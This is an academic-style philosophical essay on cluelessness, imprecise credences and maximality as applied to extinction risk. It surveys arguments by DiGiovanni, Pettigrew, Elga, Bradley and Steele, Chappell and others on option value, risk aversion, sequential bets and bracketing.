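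To compare two options directly, Vinding subtracts the midpoints of their ranges and divides by the sum of their half-widths. A drawback is that this ignores correlation between the options. For *H* and *A* the formula gives 0.1*V*/0.6*V*, or one sixth, however closely they move together. A separate clause covers cases in which one option is better on every function, but it doesn't apply if there is even one exception. Suppose *H* − *A* ran from −0.01*V* to 0.11*V* while *H* and *A* kept their ranges. The direct comparison would still give one sixth, whereas the first formula, applied to the differences, would give about 0.83. Clifton makes the related criticism that adding the same background consequences to both options can reverse the verdict. He would rather use the midpoint of the differences, although he notes that it can rank options in a circle.

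Another common reply is that unforeseen consequences cancel out. DiGiovanni rejects this for much the same reason Greaves gave about complex cluelessness, and adds that discovering one new consideration can upset an exact balance.

Ben West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, suggests that unawareness comes from a shortage of thinking time. People may know the relevant facts without having worked out everything that follows from them. On this model, they can estimate and bound how unaware they are, which helps them decide how long to keep deliberating. This approach seems promising for dangers such as complacency at AI companies, which someone could think of by reflecting on how companies behave, but less so for questions such as how extraterrestrials would treat an AI civilisation, because nobody has the relevant facts.

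The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that people are also unaware of many things when they make ordinary decisions, and presumably aren't clueless about those decisions. DiGiovanni replies that coarse understanding prevents a comparison only when the result depends on arbitrary choices about the missing details. He thinks people understand ordinary problems well enough to avoid this, but not the good of the whole universe. The immediate effects of some AI safety work are more like ordinary problems. For example, engineers can test whether a filter stops a model from explaining how to make a pathogen, but they have no comparable test of whether humans would use the next million years better than an AI would.

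## Does the reasoning permit too much, including raising the risk of extinction?

In the standard case, maximality makes reducing the risk of extinction optional, because doing so is better on some probability functions and worse on others. Increasing the risk is optional for the same reason. Many people find that conclusion so hard to accept that they would rather give up one of the assumptions behind it.

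### The objection

Let X be an act that raises the probability of extinction by *d* and has no other effect. Its long-term gain over doing nothing is the gain from lowering the risk by *d*, with the sign reversed:

**long-term gain from X = −*d*(2*q* − 1)*V***

As *q* rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the expected value of raising the risk (X) falls from +0.2*dV* to −0.4*dV*. Neither doing nothing (N) nor reducing the risk (R) beats X on every function, so maximality permits all three. E-admissibility also permits X, because X is the best of the three whenever *q* is below 0.5.

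Some other rules avoid this result. Gamma-maximin recommends N whenever the range includes values above and below one half. The Hurwicz rule always scores X lower than R, but only because more of the range lies above one half than below it. If the range ran from 0.3 to 0.6 instead, the rule would always score X higher than R.

The possible deaths of everyone now alive are not enough to rule X out. Suppose again that *V* is the value of 10^16 good lives and *d* is 10^-8. At *q* = 0.4, the long-term gain from X is equivalent to 20 million lives. Subtracting the expected loss of 80 present lives leaves a gain of 19,999,920.

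Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, shows the same imbalance by putting numbers on Parfit's two wars. He supposes that ten billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years, for a total of 10^19 years of human life. A war that kills 99% of people destroys just under 8 × 10^12 of those years if the population recovers within a thousand years. A war that kills everyone destroys over 9 × 10^18 more. But if those years of life might be bad, a ratio this large makes present deaths almost irrelevant on every function that puts *q* noticeably below one half.

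X and R are also exact opposites. If X is worse than doing nothing on every function, then R is better than doing nothing on every function, leaving aside what R costs. So no one can consistently hold that X has clearly worse consequences than doing nothing while R's consequences are unclear. Someone who wants to forbid X but leave R optional needs either a reason that doesn't depend on consequences or a third option that is better than X.

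### Four replies

| Reply | Does it forbid X? | Does it require R? |
|---|---|---|
| There is a moral constraint against killing | Yes, unless consequences can override it too easily | No |
| One should cooperate with people who hold other values | Yes, as a principle of restraint | Only if one must also promote what others want |
| Some other moral view might be correct | Yes, if that view forbids X and has enough weight | Only if that view also requires protecting people |
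| The representor is not so wide | Yes, if *q* is above one half on every function | Yes, if R costs little enough |

Most people think it is wrong to kill innocent people even when doing so would have good effects. A constraint of this kind applies to X whether or not the future is good, and it can guide someone who is clueless about the total consequences, as DiGiovanni says of rules against dishonesty. A commenter objects that, for all anyone knows, telling the truth might cause more dishonesty elsewhere. But a rule against lying forbids people to lie and doesn't require them to minimise the total number of lies, and a rule against killing works the same way.

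Whether a constraint rules out X on every function depends on how the constraint works, though. Greaves points out that a value function can represent almost any moral theory if it may differ from one agent to another, and that the functions in a representor might no longer disagree once they include agent-relative reasons. But suppose causing a death is *k* times as bad as the loss of one good life. With 10^16 future lives at stake, X is ruled out on every function only if *k* is above 250,000. With 10^24, *k* must be above 25 trillion. Few people who believe in constraints would set *k* that high.

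A more natural view is that consequences override the constraint only when they clearly favour breaking it. In the standard case they don't, because X is worse than doing nothing on some functions, so the constraint holds however large *V* is. But if someone thinks that bad futures are three times as large as good ones, survival is bad in expectation on every function from 0.4 to 0.7, and only a much stricter constraint could forbid X. It is also less clear whether the constraint forbids acts that raise the risk as a side effect. X at *d* = 10^-8 raises each person's chance of dying by one in a hundred million, and people impose larger risks on each other whenever they drive. An agent who does X to bring about extinction intends the deaths, but someone who speeds up a risky technology for its benefits does not.

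None of this makes R a duty. A constraint against killing only forbids certain acts, so someone who does nothing about the risk of extinction complies with it.

Cooperation is another reason for restraint. According to Pettigrew, Parfit thought most people would agree that a war that kills everyone is worse than one that kills 99%. A person who does X therefore risks something most people want to keep, although her own values don't clearly support taking that risk. If the worry is only that others would resist or stop trusting her, that is another consequence to weigh against 0.2*dV*. But she might accept a principle that nobody should impose an irreversible outcome on others without a clear reason, which would rule out X however large the future is.

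She would need a stronger principle to have a duty to reduce the risk, namely that she should help others get what they want when her own values don't settle what to do. Most people alive today want to survive. But the animals and digital minds whose prospects make *q* so uncertain can't tell anyone what they want, and it isn't obvious that cooperation should leave them out.

She may be unsure whether any such constraint exists. If she compares the moral views by counting lives, the size of the future again outweighs everything else. She could instead scale each view so that the largest value at stake counts as 1. X is then worth between −1 and +0.5 on the consequentialist view, and −1 on the view that forbids killing. If her credence in the second view is above one third, X is worse than doing nothing on every function. R is still optional, because a ban on killing doesn't favour it. R would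 become required if the second view also included a duty to protect living people and gave R a value of 1. Scaling the views differently would change the threshold.

She could also decide how much weight to give each moral view. In comments that Aldred and Tremlett published, Clifton is reluctant to override other plausible moral views because an option is best on just one function. X has roughly this little support. But R's consequentialist support is also far from unanimous, so on this approach she would use other moral views to decide about R as well.

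### Is the range too wide?

The remaining reply is that anyone who reaches this conclusion must have misjudged the evidence. In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, Chappell (2026) thinks people can reasonably expect starting a nuclear war to be bad from an impartial point of view. He is more confident of this than he is that the premises of DiGiovanni's argument are all true, so he rejects the argument, much as most philosophers reject arguments that nobody knows whether the external world exists.

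Chappell also proposes a principle he calls value correlation, which holds that acts that look good in the short run are more likely to be good than bad in the long run. Saving a life, for example, probably has more good effects than bad ones. The principle is plausible for ordinary acts but harder to apply to extinction. A commenter points out that humans currently do massive harm to farmed animals. If that harm outweighs the good in human lives, human survival looks bad in the short run, and the principle would count against survival.

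The same commenter imagines an "Anti-Richard", who considers everything that Richard Chappell considers and concludes that the war would be good, and asks why we should trust one over the other. Chappell replies that no neutral procedure could settle this, and that the same question arises about trusting past experience. He says people have to look at the arguments and judge. That is fair, but past experience has been a good guide so far, whereas nobody has been able to check a judgement about the next million years.

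DiGiovanni answers such appeals by arguing that nobody can directly perceive that an act is better for the world as a whole. An act is better in this sense only because of its consequences, so a belief that it is better can be no more reliable than one's beliefs about those consequences.

The conviction that X is wrong may not be about consequences. If someone became certain that survival would be slightly bad in expectation, most people would presumably still think she should not raise the risk of extinction. If so, their conviction doesn't depend on *q* being high, so it gives little reason to raise the bottom of the range.

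Having a single credence instead of a range doesn't guarantee a better result either. A person who cares only about consequences and has a precise credence of 0.45 that the future is good is required to do X, not just permitted to, unless its drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

### Pettigrew's argument from aversion to risk

Pettigrew reaches a similar conclusion without imprecise credences. He presented the argument in the 2022 paper and again in the philosophy journal *The Monist*, in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024). Its steps are roughly these:

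1. The future might be long and happy (worth *w*), middling (worth *v*), cut short by extinction within a century (worth *u*), or long and miserable (worth −*t*).
2. A donation meant to secure a long, happy future might secure only a long one. Pettigrew supposes that it lowers the probability of extinction by 6*ε*, where *ε* is tiny, and raises that of the happy future by 3*ε*, the middling one by 2*ε* and the miserable one by *ε*.
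3. The donation has positive expected value if 3*w* + 2*v* is greater than 6*u* + *t*, which he considers a reasonable assumption.
4. But rational people need not maximise expected value, because they may be averse to risk.
5. When a choice affects other people, the chooser should adopt a combination of their attitudes to risk, giving more weight to the more cautious ones.
6. Given enough caution, she should prefer to make extinction more likely.

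Pettigrew supports the fourth step with the example of a birdwatcher, Sheila, who enjoys every new species equally. She is certain to see 49 new species at one nature reserve. At another, she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none, an average of 50. It seems reasonable for her to choose the first reserve.

Lara Buchak's theory of risk allows this by giving extra weight to worse outcomes. One version squares the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome. The 50% chance of 100 species then gets a weight of 25%, so the second reserve is worth only 25 to Sheila. According to Mogensen (2024), Buchak has also argued that people should by default be highly cautious when their decisions mainly affect future individuals.

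Suppose the happy and miserable futures each have a probability of 1%, are equally large, and matter far more than the other two. The donation in step 2 then has an expected value of 2*εw*. With the squared probabilities, a small increase in the chance of the happy future is multiplied by 0.02, and a small increase in the chance of the miserable one by 1.98, so the donation is worth about −1.92*εw*. A donation that made extinction more likely and the other three futures less likely would have a positive value.

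This argument differs from the objection to maximality in two ways. First, Pettigrew's agent assigns a precise probability to everything, so better information about *q* need not change her mind. At a credence of exactly 0.7, the squared rule values survival at 0.49*V* − 0.51*V* = −0.02*V*, slightly worse than certain extinction, although its expected value is +0.4*V*. Second, raising the risk is the better choice for her, whereas under maximality it is only one of several permissible choices.

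Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) replied in the same issue of *The Monist* with *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*. They first question why anyone should adopt other people's attitudes to risk, except as their legal proxy or elected representative. Pettigrew's example is a lead hiker who must decide whether to keep climbing in bad weather without being able to consult the hikers roped to her. He thinks she should turn back because some of them are cautious. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty not to impose serious risks of harm without consent explains the case better, since it also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky operation on a consenting patient. They claim only that this duty fits people's intuitions better than Pettigrew's proposal does, not that it exists. If it does exist, it would also count against X.

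They also argue that the proposal fails for future people, because today's choices affect who will exist and how cautious they will be. Suppose a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties, who would have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. Or she can wait until her stable thirties and have a different child, who would certainly have a satisfied life but would grow up to love risk. If she goes by the attitude of the child she has, she will always conclude that she should have had the other one. This is a serious problem for the fifth step, but someone could drop that step and be cautious herself.

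Their last objection applies even to her. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to prevent a miserable future by making a happy or middling one more likely than by making extinction more likely. Working directly to prevent bad futures may also help people now alive, who would find it much easier to accept than efforts to raise the risk of extinction. And attempts to cause extinction might fail and leave the world worse.

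The point about direct work can also count against X under maximality. Let S be an act that has a probability *p* of turning a bad future into a good one. Ignoring the chance that humanity dies out anyway, S is worth 2(1 − *q*)*pV*. At *q* = 0.4, that is 1.2*pV*, while X is worth 0.2*dV*. If *p* is more than a sixth of *d*, S beats X on every function from 0.4 to 0.7, so X is impermissible under maximality. Even for a person certain that the future will be bad, S would beat X if *p* exceeded half of *d*, because turning a bad future into a good one is worth twice as much as preventing it.

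This is the only argument from consequences that forbids raising the risk without requiring anyone to reduce it, since R is still better than S when *q* is high. But it depends on how easily people can prevent bad futures, which nobody has measured. In the earlier example with four options, S had a probability of only 0.15*d*, which is just too low to rule out X.

### Everyday choices

Maximality also permits a great deal on subjects other than extinction. Greaves's everyday examples of complex cluelessness include personal decisions, such as choosing a career, and government decisions, such as whether to go to war or whether to raise taxes to pay for schools. The problem remains even for someone who cares only about their own family, because the arguments about what would be best for the family can be just as inconclusive.

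Greaves draws a conclusion about how people feel in such situations, not about which decision rule is correct. She thinks that being paralysed by every inconclusive choice is close to a mental illness, and that the unease some people feel about charity may be excessive in the same way. If that unease isn't excessive, her three conditions for complex cluelessness don't explain it, and the right account of cluelessness may not involve imprecise credences at all.

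For many of these choices, the permissive answer seems correct. Few people think that everyone faced with the same arguments about having children must make the same decision. So the fact that maximality permits more than one option counts against it only when one of those options seems clearly wrong.

The same problem could arise in everyday life. Magnus Vinding argues in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* that if the representor has to allow for every strange possibility, maximality may not support even ordinary safety precautions. DiGiovanni replies that people understand ordinary problems well enough. This works if the aim is to avoid an injury, but he concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any act to any other on the ground that it is better for the universe as a whole. An impartial altruist who agrees with him needs other moral reasons to take precautions,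 just as she needs them to reject X.

Chappell thinks this confuses the claim that someone may not yet know the answer to a hard question, or even which way further thought would take her, with the much stronger claim that nobody could reach a reasonable answer, however carefully they looked into it. Everyday dilemmas support only the weaker claim, so the case for a wide range of *q* has to come from the evidence about the far future.

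### Should functions at the edge count for less?

Vinding's essay also proposes a way to make maximality less permissive. In one of its examples, a group of beings will be tortured for life unless someone acts. On the least favourable function, acting adds a nanosecond of torture, and on the most favourable one, it prevents all the torture. Maximality therefore permits doing nothing. Vinding thinks a single function at the edge of the representor shouldn't be enough to make inaction permissible, and that one act can be better than another to some degree even when the functions don't all agree.

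The standard case is much less one-sided, because a third of the range from 0.4 to 0.7 lies below one half and X's possible gain is half as large as its possible loss. So one could not reasonably ignore the functions that favour X as a few outliers.

On Vinding's simple measure of how much better an act is than doing nothing, R scores one third and X minus one third. R is therefore somewhat better than doing nothing and X somewhat worse, so both acts have a verdict again. But in this case R's score is positive exactly when the midpoint of the range for *q* is above one half, so the measure favours the same act as a single credence of 0.55, the midpoint, would. If the bottom of the range were 0.3 instead of 0.4, both scores would be zero, and if it were any lower, X would score higher than R.

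Precision has therefore returned for the choice between acting and not acting, although the score still shows how strongly the range supports the verdict. The old problem of vague endpoints returns too. Clifton thinks that in practice they are too vague for anyone to say that one act is better than another even to some degree. Mogensen is unsure what an answer in degrees would mean, because maximality addresses whether one should prefer one act to another, which seems to be a yes-or-no question.

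Vinding also suggests sorting the functions by how well the evidence supports them, without giving them numerical weights that could be averaged into a single credence. Suppose *q* ranges from 0.52 to 0.6 across the best-supported functions, from 0.46 to 0.65 across a larger set, and from 0.4 to 0.7 across the whole representor. R is then better than doing nothing on every function in the smallest set, but only on some functions in each of the larger sets.

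She still has to decide which set to use. If more important decisions require more inclusive sets, a decision about human extinction presumably requires the largest, and R and X are both permissible again. She could discard every value outside the smallest set, but her representor would then run from 0.52 to 0.6, and she would need evidence that rules out every value below one half.

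## Can learning more later or dividing one's effort settle the choice?

Nobody today has evidence that rules out every value of *q* below one half, but people living a few centuries from now might. If humanity survives, they can act on what they learn, and could even decide to end civilisation. Extinction can't be undone, so surviving for now seems to keep both possibilities open. The benefit of doing so is called option value.

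Rozendal, in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, quotes two philosophers who have argued that humanity's survival keeps later choices open. Nick Bostrom wrote in 2013 that people who are deeply unsure about their ultimate aims should see great option value in preserving humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. William MacAskill wrote in 2014 that if humanity survives, it can always let itself go extinct later or, more realistically, greatly reduce its numbers.

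### How much option value would be enough?

Let *c* be the probability that survivors recognise a bad future and avert it, at no further gain or loss. They might do this by dying out, or by deciding not to settle space. An averted future is worth zero instead of −*B*, so the formula for an act that lowers the risk of extinction by *d* becomes

**long-term gain = *d*[*qG* − (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*)*B*]**

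In the standard case, where good and bad futures are equally large, the gain at *q* = 0.4 is 0.4 − 0.6(1 − *c*), in units of *dV*, which is positive when *c* is above one third. The gain rises with *q*, so the act would then be better than doing nothing on every probability function from 0.4 to 0.7. Maximality would then require the act if the sacrifice were small enough, and would forbid raising the risk.

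The threshold depends on what survivors do and how bad the bad futures are.

| Assumption | *c* needed for a gain at *q* = 0.4 |
|---|---|
| Survivors turn bad futures into good ones | above 1/6 |
| Survivors reduce bad futures to zero (standard case) | above 1/3 |
| As in the standard case, but they also end 10% of good futures by mistake | above 2/5 |
| As in the standard case, but bad futures are three times as large as good ones | above 7/9 |

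Mistakes matter because, as Rozendal points out, a small group with the power to end civilisation might use it even when the future looks overwhelmingly positive.

It is also easy to count option value twice. Someone who expects people to correct their worst mistakes may already have allowed for this when she judged how likely and how bad bad futures are. If so, *q* and *B* already reflect the corrections, and she shouldn't add their value again.

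### Would people in a bad future avert it?

An option is worth keeping if one might need it and couldn't get it back. Rozendal thinks human civilisation roughly meets these conditions, since nobody could choose to bring humanity back. But an option is useless unless its holder can and will use it well, so future people would have to be able and willing to change course.

According to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, this would require future people to have better values than ours, or a better understanding of what settling space would be like. They would also have to act on moral reasons even when settling would be very profitable, and coordinate so well that no group went ahead anyway. But people like that would probably have made the future good anyway. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the disvalue to come from futures under indifferent or malicious agents, who would decide less well than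 people today.

The forum post *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* collects several versions of this objection. Lukas Gloor says that people worry most about a future that goes wrong by accident and can't be put right, not one run by careful, well-meaning thinkers. DiGiovanni notes that if people settle space before they have reflected together, the distances between their civilisations could make it very hard to agree on anything afterwards. AI systems that had permanently taken control would also leave humans without a choice.

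So *c* must measure the share of the expected badness that survivors would avert, not the share of bad futures. Suppose mild and severe bad futures are equally likely, with a badness of 0.2*V* and 1.8*V* respectively, and survivors would avert 80% of the mild ones and 5% of the severe ones. They would avert 42.5% of bad futures, which is above the threshold of one third, but only 12.5% of the expected badness. At *q* = 0.4, preventing extinction would therefore lower expected value by 0.125*dV*.

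Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimated option value at 0.07, in arbitrary units, when they modelled the value of the future with a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to 0.9. They consider this fairly moderate, but it is large relative to the harm it would offset. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped and centred on zero, bad futures contribute an expected disvalue of about 0.22, so survivors would avert nearly a third of it. With *c* at 0.3, the worst result in the standard case shrinks from −0.2*dV* to −0.02*dV*, so option value of this size would remove most of the possible loss.

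This estimate is very uncertain. If *c* could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5, the gain ranges from −0.14*dV* to 0.55*dV*, and the comparison is still indeterminate. *c* is also probably lowest on the probability functions where *q* is lowest, because a person who expects future people to be callous will expect more bad futures and fewer attempts to avert them.

Even reflection might not help much if future people start from bad values. A commenter on the forum post thinks reflective humans might still endorse harsh retribution, or accept enormous suffering for the sake of enormous happiness. The commenter compares such people to AI systems whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips and that reflect on whether to make them green or blue.

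Gloor accepts part of the argument. Our descendants may discover considerations that change how everyone thinks about the worst risks, and some of these risks would remain even after long reflection. He concludes that option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, but not overwhelmingly so. It is also a reason to prevent any other irreversible outcome, including a permanent dystopia.

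### Learning before choosing

Instead of relying on descendants, someone could try to learn more before deciding whether to reduce the risk of extinction. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, for a person with precise credences, looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers expected value. She can choose the best option for each possible result, and on average this does at least as well as choosing one option for all of them.

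Evidence of known reliability can settle the choice even when her credence is a range. Suppose a study reports whether the future will be good or bad, and the report is right 75% of the time according to every probability function in her set. A report that the future will be good would move her range from 0.4 to 0.7 up to about 0.67 to 0.88, and a report that it will be bad would move it down to about 0.18 to 0.44, so she would know what to do in either case.

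Waiting for the report and following it is worth (*q* − 0.25)*dV*, which is 0.15*dV* at *q* = 0.4 and 0.45*dV* at *q* = 0.7. At those values, acting at once is worth −0.2*dV* and 0.4*dV*, and doing nothing is worth zero. So waiting is better on every function, and this holds for any accuracy above 70%. But if the delay forfeits more than a ninth of the reduction in risk, acting at once is better when *q* is 0.7.

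But nobody could know that a study of the next million years was right 75% of the time. If its accuracy might be as low as 50%, then on some of her credence functions its report is no evidence either way, so a hopeful report would leave the bottom of her range at 0.4.

Other evidence can make matters worse. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, describe two urns of ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how many of each are in either urn. A fair coin decides which urn a marble is drawn from. A bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

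Someone who doesn't know how the coin landed should be exactly 50% confident of black, because the two urns average out on every function. The bet is then worth 1. But if she learns which urn the coin picked, her credence in black spreads to the whole range from 0 to 1 (this is called dilation), because that urn might contain no black marbles or only black marbles. The value of the bet then ranges from −1 to 3.

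If she follows Gamma-maximin, she can foresee that she will refuse the bet whichever urn she is told it is. Learning is therefore worth nothing to her and ignorance is worth 1, so she should pay any sum below 1 not to be told. Maximality permits her either to bet or to refuse once she knows the urn, so she can't predict what she will do. On the function that puts all the black marbles in the first urn, learning is worth 1.5 if she would bet only on the first urn, but −0.5 if she would bet only on the second. So learning is neither clearly better nor clearly worse than paying a little to stay ignorant, and maximality permits both.

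This seems odd, because Good's theorem applies to each function taken separately. Bradley and Steele explain it by imagining the functions as members of a committee. Each member would want the evidence if she alone were going to use it, but the committee will make the later choice together and might not choose as she would.

Bradley and Steele also prove that maximality never forbids learning. After hearing the evidence, the committee might do what any given member would have done, and she expects that to be at least as good as not learning. They argue that no plausible rule for imprecise credences does better, so they replace the principle that paying to avoid free evidence is always irrational with a weaker one, that paying to avoid it should never be the only permissible choice.

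The urn example may have a counterpart in questions about the future. Suppose someone learned that nearly all future minds will be digital, but had no idea whether such minds tend to be happy. Her range for *q* could easily widen from 0.4–0.7 to something like 0.2–0.8. Maximality always permits more research on the far future, but that research may not bring her closer to a verdict.

### Dividing one's effort

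A donor can divide money between options. In the earlier case with four options, as *q* rose from 0.4 to 0.7, the value of reducing extinction risk (R) rose from −0.2 to 0.4, and the value of making bad futures less likely (S) fell from 0.18 to 0.09. A modest sure benefit (M) was worth 0.1 on every function. Assume returns are proportional to effort, so half the money has half the effect. If the donor puts a share *x* into R and the rest into S, the mix is worth 0.18 − 0.38*x* at *q* = 0.4 and 0.09 + 0.31*x* at *q* = 0.7.

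| Share spent on R | Value at *q* = 0.4 | Value at *q* = 0.7 | Better on every function than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.20 | 0.40 | neither nothing nor M |
| 60% | −0.05 | 0.28 | neither nothing nor M |
| 45% | 0.01 | 0.23 | doing nothing |
| 13% | 0.13 | 0.13 | doing nothing, and M |
| 0% | 0.18 | 0.09 | doing nothing |

The mix is better than doing nothing on every function as long as less than about 47% goes to R. It also beats M on every function if R's share is between about 3% and 21%. So maximality, which permitted M when the donor had to choose a single option, forbids it once she can divide her money. Thornley's lottery over R and S gave similar numbers, but Clifton's complaint about the coin toss doesn't apply here, because the donor actually funds both.

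With about 13% in R, the hedge is perfect, and the mix is worth 0.13 whatever the value of *q*. This is the best mix under gamma-maximin. Minimising the largest possible shortfall instead means putting about 45% into R, which is never more than 0.17 worse than the best option. Neither mix is preferred under maximality. R alone is best when *q* is 0.7 and S alone is best when *q* is 0.4, so no mix beats either of them on every function. Every division is therefore permissible, including putting everything into R, which does harm if *q* is 0.4.

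This last result depends on returns being proportional to effort, which they often aren't. If effects instead grow with the square root of spending, a quarter of the money achieves half the effect. Moving 5% of the budget from R to S then reduces R's effect by only 2.5% and achieves 22% of S's full effect. The mix is worth about −0.15 at *q* = 0.4 and 0.41 at *q* = 0.7, which is better than R alone at both ends, so putting everything into R is impermissible under maximality. Putting everything into S is still permissible, because any money spent on R does harm at *q* = 0.4.

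Fixed costs have the opposite effect. If S achieves nothing until it is fully funded, every mix does harm at *q* = 0.4.

To protect against uncertainty about *q*, a divided effort also needs at least one part that is good wherever the other is bad. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought paper, argues that many projects can substantially influence the long-term future in ways other than reducing existential risk, which gives some hope of finding an option like S. But DiGiovanni's doubts about unforeseen consequences apply to such projects too. If both R and S do harm on some function, every mix of them does harm on that function.

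### Elga's two bets

People also divide their efforts over time, often without planning to. A foundation may consider one grant in January and another in July, and judge each on its own. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that judging choices separately in this way causes problems for anyone with imprecise credences.

Suppose someone's credence in a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow, runs from 10% to 80%. She cares only about money and values every dollar equally. She knows that she will be offered two bets, one right after the other, and that her opinion about H won't change in between.

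| Choice | If H is true | If H is false | Expected value at 10% | Expected value at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A only | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B only | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Each bet is better than nothing on some functions and worse on others, so maximality permits her to decline Bet A and then decline Bet B. But if she declines both, she gets nothing, when accepting both would have guaranteed her $5. Elga's main premise is that no perfectly rational person would do this. Anyone with a precise credence would accept at least one of the bets, because Bet A is worth taking at any credence below 60% and Bet B at any credence above 40%.

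The same thing could happen with policies about the long-term future. In units of *dV*, R gains 1 if the future is good and loses 1 if it is bad. Suppose a second policy strictly limits the creation of digital minds, and in expectation loses 0.8 if the future is good and gains 1.2 if it is bad. As *q* rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the limit's value falls from 0.4 to −0.2. Each policy is optional on its own, but together they are worth 0.2 whether the future is good or bad. If *dV* is worth a million lives, a foundation that rejects R in January and the limit in July gives up the equivalent of 200,000 lives.

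When the only alternative is doing nothing, maximality permits the foundation to pay for lowering the risk of extinction one year and for raising it by the same amount the next. The foundation would then have spent money both years with no net effect on the risk.

### Replies to Elga

Elga concludes that rational people must have precise credences. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a forum post summarising Elga's paper of the same name, gives this as a reason not to worry about DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness. But Elga allows that the same evidence might make more than one precise credence rational, so his argument doesn't settle whether one's credence in a good future should be 0.45 or 0.55.

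Another reply is to choose a stricter decision rule. Elga considers evaluating every bet at the midpoint of one's range, here 45%. He objects that if the evidence is too vague to support an exact credence, it is hard to see how it could require someone to value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45. Gamma-maximin does better. Someone who follows it and takes Bet A will also take Bet B, because that raises her lowest expected value from −$5 to +$5. If she declines Bet A, she will decline Bet B. If she plans ahead, she takes both. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) concedes that he was wrong to think gamma-maximin could permit declining both, but notes that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, as in the case of the urns.

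Perhaps declining Bet A should change what she believes. If her range narrowed to 60–80% when she declined it, she would take Bet B. Elga thinks declining a bet gives her no reason to change her belief, just as putting on a rain poncho is no evidence that it will rain. If Builes and colleagues are right, she may settle on a precise credence above 60%, but Elga denies that she could be required to.

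The most promising reply is to evaluate the whole sequence of choices. Accepting both bets is better than declining both on every probability function, so maximality forbids a plan to decline both. According to Mogensen, anyone who criticises the person for declining both must then accept that a series of choices can be irrational even when each choice in it is rational.

Elga's objection concerns an agent called Sally, who is offered Bet B. In one case she has already declined Bet A, and in the other nobody offered it to her. Accepting Bet B would have exactly the same consequences in both cases, and she cares about nothing else, so Elga doesn't see how she could be required to accept it in the first case but not in the second. Elga thinks a rule against breaking her plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors if she has no desire to keep to those plans.

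Some philosophers answer that people who stick to their plans do better, by their own standards, than people who reconsider at every step. Isaac Levi accepted that a rational person may decline both bets, and thought that forbidding this would make people's judgements of probability too rigid over time. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele argue that Elga assumes too much about rationality and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

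Elga seems right that Sally has no new reason to accept Bet B once Bet A is gone. But this matters less to a foundation, which can often avoid the problem by adopting a budget for the whole year, so that it makes one choice among combinations of grants. If it can't foresee what people will propose in July, it can at least check new proposals against those it has turned down. Unlike Bet A, a rejected grant is often still available six months later, and the foundation can then fund it along with the new proposal.

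Planning ahead in this way rules out only the combinations that are worse than some other combination on every function. In the example with two policies, the foundation cannot reject both policies, but it can adopt R alone, the limit alone, or both. Each of these options is best for some values of *q* between 0.4 and 0.7, so the foundation can plan its whole year consistently and still leave the risk of extinction as it is.

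## What reasons remain if the far future gives no verdict?

A foundation that can't rank its options by their total consequences can still predict some of their effects. A bednet will probably protect the child who sleeps under it, however the grant affects the next million years. Under impartial consequentialism, the foundation can't decide on that basis, because benefits to people now alive are too small to settle an indeterminate comparison of totals. Kollin and colleagues propose a change to the theory, called bracketing, under which one sets aside the consequences one is clueless about and decides by the rest.

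### Two ways to bracket

Kollin and colleagues start with a list of beneficiaries, which could be people, parts of people's lives, or regions of space and time. An option is better for a beneficiary, or for a group, if it does at least as well as the alternative on every probability function and better on at least one.

Bottom-up bracketing considers beneficiaries one at a time, drops everyone for whom the comparison between options is indeterminate, and adds up the value for the rest. Top-down bracketing considers every group for which the comparison is determinate and that cannot be enlarged without making the comparison indeterminate. An option ranks higher if it is at least as good for all of these groups and better for at least one. If it is better for some groups and worse for others, the options are not ranked.

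Their main example is their version of Mogensen's charity case, in which a donation may affect whether humanity uses up its resources. The table breaks down the expected values by beneficiary.

| Beneficiary | Against Malaria Foundation | Make-A-Wish Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | 10 | 0 |
| Critically ill child | 0 | 1 |
| The future | −70 to 5 | 5 |
| Total | −60 to 15 | 6 |

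According to Kollin and colleagues, the comparison for the future is indeterminate, like the comparison of totals, so both versions of bracketing leave the future out. The comparison for the two children together is 10 against 1, so both versions recommend the Against Malaria Foundation.

The printed numbers don't quite support this. The future is worth at most 5 with bednets, so it is never better than with wishes, and it is worse on every function that values it below 5. By the paper's definition, wishes are then better for the future. Bottom-up bracketing therefore drops nobody, and the total stays indeterminate. Top-down bracketing gives two largest groups with conflicting verdicts, since bednets are better for the two children while wishes are better for the ill child and the future.

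The example is easy to repair. If bednets might also make depletion less likely, so that the range for its probability starts at 0.2 instead of 0.3, the future is worth −70 to 20 with bednets. The comparison with 5 is then indeterminate, and both versions recommend bednets as intended. But the mistake shows that bracketing is limited, since it removes an effect that could be good or bad but not one whose direction is known and whose size could be anything from zero to enormous.

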